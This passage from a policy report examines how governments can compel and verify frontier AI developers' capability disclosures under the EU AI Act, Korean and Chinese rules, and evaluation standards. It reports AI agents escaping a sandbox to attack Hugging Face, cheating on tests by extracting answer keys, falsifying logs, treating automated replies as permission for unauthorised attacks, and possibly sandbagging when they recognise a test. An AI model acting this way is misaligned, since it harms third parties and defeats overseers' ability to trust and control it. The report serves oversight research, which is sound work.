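Article 93 contains the strongest measures. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Although the article uses the word "request", the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

The conditions for these measures are inconsistent. The Commission can ask for risk reduction only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, but the clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall does not repeat this condition. Taken literally, this means the Commission needs an evaluation to make Calder add a safeguard to Heron, but not to take Heron off the market. A court would probably not accept that, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate and a withdrawal is far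 more drastic than a safeguard. Another clause lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and representatives of foreign companies, but not with Article 55. If Calder tested Heron badly, the Commission could test the model itself or fine Calder, but it could not use that clause to order a better test.

Calder can also offer to settle by promising, during a dialogue, to give Heron only to the water utilities until they have patched their software. The Commission can make the promise binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. If Calder breaks the promise, the Commission can reopen any proceedings it closed.

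All this could take months. For urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. It can do so only if there is both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie finding that the developer has infringed the Act. A developer about to release Heron without safeguards would probably be infringing the Act, which requires it to reduce systemic risk.

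A developer ordered to keep a model off the market could challenge this emergency power in court. The regulation cites two provisions of the Act as its authority, and they allow the Commission to set arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings about fines. Neither mentions such orders, so the developer could argue that the Commission had given itself a power that legislators had not granted it. The regulation also sets no expiry date for interim measures, whereas a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse after 45 days. Article 93 does not require the Commission to say what would end a restriction.

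Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer if it finds that the developer, intentionally or negligently, broke the Act's rules, failed to answer a request properly, ignored a requested measure or refused access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The Commission must first send Calder its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. Calder can appeal to the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

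### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to some of the developers of the most advanced models and concerned security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

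Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". That title could mislead a recipient because, according to Mondaq, a company need not answer a simple request under the separate rules for AI systems. Article 91 makes no such exception for developers of general-purpose models.

During the summer, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office found that the documents the two companies had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient. The commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, convened the scientific panel on 9 October.

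On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions, this time specifically about the incidents. Virkkunen explained why in an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still did not know how many incidents there had been or which had happened in Europe, and it had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, in which case a reporting deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of an incident may never start.

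Some news outlets had described the October requests as an investigation, but in November Virkkunen still spoke of opening investigations as a possible next step after requests for information. She also called testing by outside experts an obligation under the Act. Article 55 requires testing but doesn't mention outside experts, whose role comes from the code. The distinction could matter if the Commission tried to fine a company that hadn't signed the code.

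A more basic dispute is whether the Act covers these incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports this reading, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing but starts to apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

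The official's reading would close a dangerous gap, but it stretches the definition, which depends on whether a company has put the model on the market. A model does not meet that test by breaking into another company's servers. The Commission could better argue that other parts of the Act clearly cover models before release. Article 52 requires notification as soon as a developer knows that a model will cross the threshold, and Article 55 covers risks from "development". But these provisions may apply only to models that the company eventually sells. If Calder kept Heron solely for its own engineers, the Commission would have a much weaker claim to information than California, which requires summaries of risk from internal use.

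### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of AI systems above a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, to set up a way of monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The government set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and added conditions, including that the system uses the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the law took effect, officials said no existing model met all of them.

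If the ministry suspects a company of a violation, it can demand documents, inspect the company's premises and order it to stop or correct the violation. For Calder, this might mean an order to carry out a risk assessment it had skipped. The Act does not give the ministry a separate power to withdraw a model because it is dangerous. A company that ignores an order can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

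China's main relevant rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. A company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, the company needs approval before launch. The technical standard for the assessment concentrates on unlawful or politically sensitive content, discrimination, and violations of privacy and commercial rights. Its core does not include testing whether Heron can break into a water system. A national AI safety framework from 2025 does discuss loss of control and help with weapons, but it is guidance and does not require companies to report such capabilities.

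Chinese officials have more room to act once a service is running. When illegal content is found, the company must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. During an inspection, the company must explain its training data and how its algorithms work. Regulators can issue a warning, order corrections within a set time and, if the company refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service. The Interim Measures do not cover a model that a company develops and uses without offering it to the public in China, so Calder could use Heron internally without filing anything under them.

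## What makes a capability disclosure satisfactory?

A developer can meet every deadline in these laws and still leave officials unable to judge whether its model is dangerous. Calder stated that Heron broke into a simulated water system in four attempts out of ten. Officials can do little with that figure unless they also know which version of Heron Calder tested, what tools the model had, how long each attempt lasted and what result would have changed Calder's plans.

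### A test that a regulator could apply

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) is a reporting standard written for this problem, with 28 criteria developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological capabilities, though McCaslin and colleagues think they could extend it fairly easily to cyberattacks and automated AI research. A grader gives a report one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. Developers must put all the information in one document, so they get no credit for details published elsewhere.

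STREAM grades only the quality of reporting, so a report on a badly designed test can get full marks if it lets readers see the test's flaws. A regulator therefore has to judge both whether the report contains enough information to assess the evidence and whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion. The questions below draw largely on STREAM and add a duty to correct the report.

| Question | A satisfactory answer about Heron | An answer to send back |
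|---|---|---|
| Which model, with which tools? | The exact version, how it differs from the one Calder will release, and the hacking tools it could use | "Heron" |
| Which capability, and in whose hands? | Breaking into water utilities' control software, unaided, for an attacker with little training | "Cybersecurity" |
| How hard did the testers try? | Hours per attempt, prompts, extra training, computing budget | "Extensive testing" |
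| What were the results, and how uncertain are they? | Four successes in ten attempts, a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 74%, and the results of every other set-up | "Heron sometimes succeeded" |
| How do they compare with the threshold? | The legal limit of 50% lies inside the interval, so ten attempts cannot settle the matter | "Below the threshold" |
| Which safeguards were on? | Results with safeguards on and off, and the effort spent on getting past them | Only the results with safeguards on |
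| What did the testers leave out? | No tests on power grids, and no attempt longer than a weekend | No gaps listed |
| Who checked? | The verifier's name, what it saw, whether it repeated the test, and who could edit its findings | "Outside experts reviewed our work" |
| When will Calder correct the report? | Within a set number of days of any result, new version or new tool that could move Heron across the threshold | "As appropriate" |

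The interval in the fourth row is wide because it is based on only ten attempts. The verifier's seven in ten gives an interval of 35% to 93%, which also contains the 50% limit, so on these numbers alone neither side has shown whether Heron is over it. If Calder ran 200 attempts and still got 40%, the interval would shrink to about 33% to 47%, and Calder could reasonably claim that Heron is under the limit in the conditions it tested. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, the American standards agency NIST found that common benchmark practices often fail to quantify uncertainty adequately.

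A law also has to specify which part of the interval counts. If officials look only at the middle figure, a developer can stop testing after ten lucky attempts. Using the lower end would reward whichever company tested least. Using the upper end counts uncertainty against the developer, which gives it a reason to run more attempts, but a harmless model may stay restricted while its developer pays for more testing.

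STREAM doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the policy institute IAPS, offers a single format for reporting the risks of such use, meant to satisfy three regulatory frameworks, including Europe's code.

### "We did not observe it" and "the model cannot do it"

If Heron had failed all ten attempts, Calder would not have enough evidence to report that Heron cannot attack water systems. A model that succeeds on one attempt in five would still fail ten in a row about 11% of the time.

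The calculation is short. If Heron's true success rate is p, and each attempt is independent of the others, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failures in a row, with no successes | Highest true success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
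| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For large numbers of attempts, dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. Even a 3% success rate may be too high if failure has no consequences for an attacker. Someone who could run Heron 100 times, with a 3% chance of success each time, would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. If Heron failed each time because Calder's engineers forgot to install a program it needed, 100 failures provide no more evidence than one. Ten attempts at each of ten tasks also don't amount to 100 independent trials, because Heron may solve some tasks reliably and never solve others. The calculation also assumes that Calder counted successes correctly and that its copy of the control software resembles the systems utilities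 use.

Above all, the result only puts an upper bound on how often Heron succeeds with Calder's tools, prompts and time limits. An attacker may have better tools and prompts, or more time. The model might also recognise the test and perform below its ability, in which case running more attempts would not help.

Calder can make a stronger case that Heron lacks a capability by giving it an easier test. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state in advance which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability. Failing a hard test rules out little. But if Heron can't exploit a flaw even when Calder gives it the source code and points to the flawed file, it seems unlikely to manage an unaided attack on a real utility. If Heron passes the easy test, it may still fail the hard one, so Calder would have to test further. Whichever test Heron fails, it is more accurate to write something like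 "Heron failed 100 attempts of up to 48 hours each, with these tools" than "Heron cannot do this".

### How scoring and set-up change the answer

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks (METR, 2026). Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

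METR's standard practice is to count these runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest figure roughly level with that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest at nearly seven full-time working weeks.

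If a law restricted models with a time horizon above 40 hours, whether it restricted Sol would depend entirely on which scoring rule was used. Neither rule is obviously right. Finding an answer key hidden in a test doesn't show that a model can do the work. But if the question is whether Heron can break into a system, a break-in by a forbidden route is still relevant, because an attacker wouldn't be bound by the testers' rules. A regulator therefore has to choose a rule that suits the capability before seeing the results.

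METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead relied on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. The measurement nearly failed, but the disclosure was good because readers can see every figure, the rule behind each and the real grounds for the conclusion. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, although it reports that the company's review changed none of them.

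The software around a model can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for another OpenAI model, 62.7% and 99.9%. Testers got the lower score with the same set-up they use for every company's models, in which Astra kept only the notes it selected to carry forward. They got the higher score with features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compress long conversations. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Astra still scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features on and the reasoning setting at "none".

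Both scores are correct. The standard set-up works for comparing one company's model with another's, but a regulator who wants to know what a capable user could get out of Astra needs the higher figure, and possibly a test with even better tools.

People easily confuse scores from different set-ups. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9% in its opening paragraphs. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including TNW, then compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard set-up. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, still a very large gain. Sol's 7.8% had itself understated what that model could do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company tripled Sol's score by turning on features that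 retain reasoning and compress conversations.

When a model's score depends on the test set-up, its developer has reason to advertise the higher score but report the lower one if it faces a restriction. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure dangerous capabilities, but if Heron scored 63% under one set-up and nearly 100% under another on a test of its ability to carry out attacks, officials would need both scores and a description of each set-up.

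### What it costs to measure help to a human

For biological weapons, governments mostly want to know about "uplift", or how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Benchmarks measure this only indirectly. The direct method is to give some people a model, withhold it from others and compare what they achieve.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The trial randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous content) off. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the steps of making a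 virus from a known genetic sequence. They attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory, not counting staff time.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The interval for the ratio between the groups is too wide to show that there was no uplift. It runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut success by three-quarters, more than doubled it, or had any effect in between.

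The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results pointed to a modest benefit. In growing cells, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, which narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis combining the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

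By contrast, the computer-based study *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Both results can be true, because answering questions about a procedure is different from carrying it out by hand. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A disclosure that cites only benchmark gains may overstate the danger from novices, while citing only the laboratory result may understate it.

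Even a perfect trial of one model would be weak evidence about the next. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and they warn against treating their figures as a worst case, since models and users are both improving. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis. No regulator could demand an eight-week trial before every release. It would make more sense to run one periodically, with more participants or easier tasks, and use the results to learn which cheap benchmarks predict what people can do in a laboratory.

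### How developers' published reports score

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to grade reports on three models released in spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts scored each criterion separately, and then all three writers settled the differences. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

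None of the three reports did well. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria on its best-documented test, but only 8 of 22 on another test. The best result for Claude Opus 4 was 11 of 23, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 5 of 19. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, so the companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. No report met the other seven. No report gave a full account of elicitation, included an example question, or stated specifically what evidence would have overturned its conclusion, and these are among the details a regulator most needs.

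The omissions affected how readers understood the results. In OpenAI's report, o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI had used a version that asks for one correct answer. When the test's designers used their recommended version, which asks for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden a real gain in capability. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

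These grades are useful but limited. All three writers helped create STREAM, they examined only three reports, and they chose companies that already published more than most. The reports are also more than a year old.

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment, which covers capability tests, elicitation, human trials and outside review. Meta received a D+, xAI a D−, and Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F. Anthropic received the highest grade for information sharing, a B+. That category also counts a company's policy positions and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a regulator should not treat it as a grade for candour about capabilities.

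*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) used language models to score the public documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total. It gave safety evaluations a quarter of the weight and critical risks a fifth. Documentation from xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while most other providers fell below 60%. Seven months later, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a D− for risk assessment and criticised the company's evaluations for lacking data on AI research capabilities. The two studies differ in date and method, but the contrast is a reason not to judge a disclosure by how many sections are complete, since a company can fill in most of a template without running the most important test.

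A promise to publish is even weaker evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 64% for transparency of evaluation results based on commitments to share them, so the score doesn't reflect whether the company later shared them.

### Incomplete, mistaken and false disclosures

An incomplete disclosure lacks something the regulator needs. A mistaken one contains an honest error, and a false one contains something the developer knew was untrue. All three can produce the same misleading figure for Heron. Calder might report four successes in ten without saying that it stopped testing after a weekend. A bug in its scoring software might have recorded three successful attacks as crashes. Or Calder might have run a longer test, obtained seven successes, and told the agency that four was its best result.

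The agency can't tell these apart from the report alone. It needs the test logs, the dates of every run and any plan Calder wrote beforehand. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that, before testing, developers register with a credible outside body which results would change their conclusions. If Calder had registered a two-week test and then reported one that lasted a weekend, officials would know to ask about the difference.

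Selective reporting is harder to classify. Suppose Calder tries five set-ups and reports only the one with the lowest score. Every sentence in the report may still be true. One STREAM criterion covers whether the testers tried other major conditions and, if so, what happened. If a mandatory form required the same information, Calder would have to list the other four set-ups or give a false answer. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for presenting test results, labels each score by whether the developer, an outsider or both together reported it, and flags any score that comes only from the developer. Officials could use these labels to decide which figures to check first.

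An accurate report can also go out of date. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that a safety report should apply only to one release and one saved version of a model, and that anyone who retrains the model should test it again. The paper concerns models that anyone can download and modify, but the rule also suits Heron if Calder retrains it every few weeks. A report may need correcting even if the model stays the same, as GPT-5.6 Sol's tripled score shows. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask developers to predict how much results might improve with better tools over the next three to six months.

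The law could require Calder to correct its report only when new information could change any answer in the test above enough to affect the comparison with the threshold, which would keep the number of reports manageable. A developer that promptly corrects an honest error should be better off than one that waits for a verifier to find it.

### Full publication or a confidential filing

Publishing everything lets many more people look for mistakes. Reed and colleagues could question the virology result only because OpenAI had published the answer format, and journalists could make sense of the Astra comparison because ARC Prize had published both set-ups. A government office that received the same material in confidence might have found the errors, but it would have had fewer people to check the material and possibly only days to do so before the release.

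The case for secrecy is strongest for a small part of the material. Calder should not publish the flaws that Heron found in water systems, or the prompts that got past its safeguards. Publishing questions from a private test can ruin the test, because later models may be trained on them. Developers also have trade secrets to protect, and may write more frankly to an agency if their competitors won't see the disclosure.

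None of this justifies hiding the rest of the report, because an attacker learns little from the number of attempts, the hours allowed or the width of the interval. STREAM lets a developer leave out individual sensitive details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body confirms in the report what it has seen.

Leaving publication to the companies has not worked well lately. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford CRFM, grades companies on overall openness. It found that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit transparency reports in 2025, down from 74% in 2024. Among companies scored in both years, Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, though Writer and IBM improved.

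It is better for the developer to file a full disclosure confidentially and publish a version that omits only what it can justify withholding. The agency should compare the two, because a public summary could be accurate line by line and still mislead. The public version should answer all nine questions in the table and state what subject any withheld material covers and who has seen that material. For Heron, the agency could let Calder delay the public version while the utilities repair their software, but it should set the publication date when it grants the delay.

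## How can a government check what a developer discloses?

Calder's answers to the agency could be complete but false. To check them, the agency can run its own tests on Heron, or rely on private auditors or on evaluators who work inside the company. It can also listen to employees and victims, and examine records of the computing power Calder used.

| Means of checking | Access it needs | A false statement it can expose | What it would miss |
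|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | The model with its safeguards off, and a secure place to run it | "Heron succeeds in only four attempts out of ten" | Versions that Calder never handed over |
| Accredited private auditor | Internal documents, test logs, interviews | "We followed our own framework" | Dangers that the framework ignores |
| Evaluator inside the company | Models during training, internal records, daily contact with staff | "Heron has behaved well in internal use" | Whatever lies outside the agreed scope |
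| Whistleblower | What the employee already sees at work, plus legal protection | "We never ran a longer test" | Tests that nobody ran |
| Victim's incident report | The victim's own logs, and a way to trace the attack to a model | "Heron has never left its test environment" | Attacks that nobody noticed, and abilities not yet used |
| Computing records | Numbers of chips, running times, cloud invoices | "Heron is too small for the law to cover" | What the model can do |

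Computing records are useful because a large training run is hard to hide. Suppose each of Calder's chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second but averages 40% of that in practice. Heron's 3 × 10²⁶ operations would then take 100,000 chips about 87 days. If Calder declared only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is under the American threshold, the same chips would have needed about two weeks, so an invoice for three months would look odd. Calder could reply that it used the chips to serve customers for the rest of the time, so officials would also need logs of what the chips were running.

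Victims can reveal an AI incident before the developer does. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 attack on its systems before OpenAI confirmed that its own agents were responsible. As a technology company, Hugging Face could recognise what had happened, but a small water utility might notice only that its software had failed.

Employees can point officials to the right document if they are willing to risk retaliation. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three staff in October and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. SB 53 protects employees who go to the Attorney General or a federal authority, but that protection does not clearly extend to someone who talks to a private evaluator.

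### The British test of GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests models, sometimes before their release. In September 2026, it published a test of whether pre-release GPT-6 Astra would attack targets without authorisation (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). The test ran in a simulation with no live systems, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off.

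Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed parts of the environment. Astra still occasionally completed an attack outside them, so unclear instructions can't explain all of the behaviour.

The result is harder to interpret because Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. A developer could fairly object that a real supervisor would have refused, but a company running thousands of agents may not have a supervisor available to answer each one.

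*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, cites a simulation in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. If a disclosure contained only that comparison, officials would conclude that Astra seriously misbehaved less than half as often as Sol. In AISI's test, however, Astra completed unauthorised attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Both results may be accurate, so a government needs to be able to choose its own test.

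A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which AISI names as the main limitation of its results. Even a long series of clean runs is therefore weak evidence of how the model behaves at other times. A bad result can also mislead, since a model might attack a target because it has worked out that the target isn't real. For this reason, AISI concluded only that Astra could "possibly" attempt the same thing outside a simulation. OpenAI also acknowledged, in a 9 September addition to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

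Government tests take a long time to build and can become outdated quickly. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI disclosed that a mistake in its set-up had given the models a better starting position than it intended, and that the network had no human defenders. It also considers the results a minimum, because better tools or a larger budget could improve them. A government report should therefore include the same details about elicitation and set-up that developers must disclose by law.

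### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

After an incident, the question is what a model did rather than what it can do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside inquiry of this kind. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

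OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with METR on seven questions about the models, their instructions, their actions and their reasoning. The agreement left out earlier misbehaviour during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for preventing a repeat. METR could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. It also could not question the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

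OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way gives little information about agents that took part in the planning but not the attack. After METR pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI provided a second set of 1,196, which it selected with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. In total, METR had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. To check how complete the transcripts were, METR traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders. It concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

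OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on the board and about 700 of those had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed at learning how the automatic scorer worked rather than at stealing the answers. About 95% of the agents were copies of the research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, which led them to look for ways to cheat.

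METR also found that agents had deliberately falsified entries in at least 7% of the transcripts, which matters for anyone who checks disclosures against logs. The cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out that some agents had later succeeded in altering records. If Heron can rewrite the record of its own actions, Calder may hand over a false log without knowing it.

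METR's inquiry added an independent account of the agents' motives and cooperation, but it did not audit OpenAI's account. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming the report's claims was outside the inquiry's scope. OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's work, so agreement between the two accounts is not fully independent confirmation of either.

METR says the transcripts were too long for three people to read, so it relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These copies made errors that METR did not catch for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR saw no sign that the copies lied but isn't confident it would have noticed.

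OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, and it limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning. METR states that no undisclosed redaction was important to its conclusions. But it admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its decisions about drafting and redaction. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this, and could spend longer on the inquiry. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that METR thinks a full inquiry that traced the behaviour to its causes in training might take weeks or months.

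### Have companies kept their promise to embed evaluators?

An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't see by testing the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it has since become an embedded evaluator, but METR's findings support the argument. The research model that led the attack was never meant for release, so a check limited to products would have missed it.

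On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord in which they promised, among other things, to work with external auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic has gone furthest, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. A Reuters story carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, adds that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which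 METR may criticise publicly without revealing the redacted material.

Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. The pledge applies to METR for now. It is too early to judge whether the access will produce findings that Anthropic dislikes.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that give these assessors access according to what each evaluation needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, which were weaker than Altman's promise. On the published terms, Mowshowitz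 is right that OpenAI has met those commitments but has not yet provided employee-level access.

The work could still be valuable. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI checking specific claims, including that its models have not tried to subvert the company during internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire's work is closer to consulting, since it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

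Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. An assessor without a regulator's powers can only record that the information is unconfirmed, but a regulator that read the disclosure would know where to use those powers.

### Who has the staff, and who pays?

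The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is mainly responsible for the American government's testing, apart from the classified testing under Executive Order 14409. Congress allowed its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million in the 2024 financial year. At $250,000 a year per employee, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. METR's six days at OpenAI used computing worth 4% of that $10 million.

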